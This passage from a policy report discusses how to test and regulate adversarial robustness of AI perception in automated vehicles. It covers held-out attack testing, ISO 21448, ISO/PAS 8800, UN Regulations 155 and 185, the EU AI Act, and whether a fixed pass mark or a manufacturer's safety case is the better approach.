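The developer should hold out some types of attack for testing, because adversarially trained models often do much worse on attacks they were not trained on. It is better if an outside team chooses these types, because developers tend to think of attacks that resemble the ones already covered. Once the developer has used the results for one type to improve the defence, that type is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one.

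A developer should report robustness, clean accuracy and running time in the same table, all measured on the same configuration. A defence that is fast on small images and accurate on large ones may not be both fast and accurate at either size. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a score, AS-ADS, for comparing defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of resources. They tried it on 30 defences. It covers practical matters that robustness studies often leave out, but clean accuracy is not one of its four criteria. Any combined score can also let a defence make up for weak security by being fast and easy to explain.

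The final test should measure the vehicle's behaviour, for example how often it fails to stop. By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a missed stop show that one attack succeeds less than 1% of the time in one set of conditions. Testing five attacks at four speeds in three kinds of lighting means 60 combinations and 18,000 approaches, which is too many for a test track. A developer could search for the worst combinations in simulation and test only those on the track, provided the simulator reproduces how a printed pattern looks through the real camera.

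Whole-vehicle tests still need adaptive attacks. The study of four commercial cars used attacks designed on public models, so its result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has copied the car's own software.

### Rules for accidents and rules for attacks

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers cars that cause harm even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must look for unknown hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from those it finds, and give evidence that the risk from the rest is acceptably low. The developer sets the targets for this evidence and must justify them.

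Adversarial search suits this task because it finds failures that would take years to appear in ordinary driving, and Yan and Yin relate adversarial examples to SOTIF. However, the SOTIF standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A stop sign that a detector misreads because of ordinary graffiti is therefore a SOTIF problem, but a sign altered to fool the detector arguably is not, even if the two look the same in the camera image.

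ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more directly. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the needs of the vehicle, then present an assurance argument that the component meets them, using evidence from data, testing and monitoring. The specification doesn't set a required level of robustness, so developers have to justify one in that argument.

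Deliberate attacks fall mainly under UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity. To get approval, a carmaker must have an audited system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protections. It must also watch for new attacks after the cars are on sale. The assessment must cover the threats listed in an annex, mostly to communications, software and stored data. Adversarial patches are not on the list, but carmakers must also consider other relevant risks. Whether a sticker on a road sign counts is open to dispute, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and the attacker never touches the car.

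### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries including the United States and China can write into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it and require them to recognise each other's approvals.

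Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries of the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object, the regulation will count as adopted and could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Both versions apply only to systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over, and not to driver-assistance systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary of the drafts, the manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The drafts also require cybersecurity measures and monitoring after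 release, and regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, and that authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests.

The drafters chose not to set a fixed test. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Manufacturers may choose how to apply the comparison with a human driver. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no approach is presumed better than the others.

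That comparison could still be hard to pass for adversarial examples. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and after nearly a decade of published attacks, a manufacturer can hardly claim that such a sign was unforeseeable. The comparison is less helpful for a convincing fake diversion sign, which might also fool the human driver.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to cars?

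Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It is the only one of these rules to mention adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks.

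But Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts AI from most of the Act if it is in a product covered by certain older safety laws, which include the EU's type-approval regulations for motor vehicles. Instead, the Act amends these regulations so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Adversarial robustness can therefore become a legal requirement for cars in Europe only through those later rules.

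The existing European Union rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022, before the AI Act. They combine performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. They also give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, the closest thing to a numerical threshold in any of these texts. By the rule of three, showing compliance with this limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving nonstop. The limit covers overall safety, so a fleet that nobody has attacked could meet it with no robustness to attacks.

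### A pass mark or an argument?

A fixed threshold would let buyers and regulators compare cars and let a laboratory repeat the test. It would also prevent manufacturers from explaining away bad results and set a minimum for companies that would otherwise do very little.

The difficulty is choosing what to measure. In 2022, AARD would have met a pass mark of 40 AP50 at a budget of 8/255, so the rule would also have to specify the attack. Developers would then train against that attack, and the score would gradually become a worse measure of robustness to others. Scoring the perception model would also be unfair between vehicles, because a map or radar may compensate for a missed object in one car but not in another. A limit on missed stops, tested with attacks that an independent laboratory chooses and changes every year, would avoid much of this, though results from different years would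 be harder to compare.

A safety case can cover the whole vehicle. For the altered stop sign, the developer might claim that the detector misses the sign in 5% of attacked approaches, that the map lacks 2% of signs, and that the car therefore fails to stop in 0.1% of attacked approaches. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

This argument has a serious flaw, because multiplying 5% by 2% assumes that attacks are spread evenly over all junctions. An attacker who knows about the map will choose a junction that isn't on it, such as a temporary one at roadworks, where the failure rate is 5%. Any safety case that multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards needs to be checked for the same assumption, because an attacker can look for places where one safeguard is already missing.

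The other weakness is that the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so its value depends on reviewers who can find such flaws, and they may not be ready to do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles in 2025, partly because approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop these systems. It would probably be most sensible to combine a safety case with a few compulsory attack tests run by an independent team. Manufacturers would find it hard to explain away a failure in these tests, although passing them would not prove that the car is secure.

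The UN's AI group is preparing a reference document for June 2027, and the group responsible for Regulation 185 plans to finish its next amendments by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Until there is common guidance, each approval authority will have to decide how much evidence of robustness is enough.
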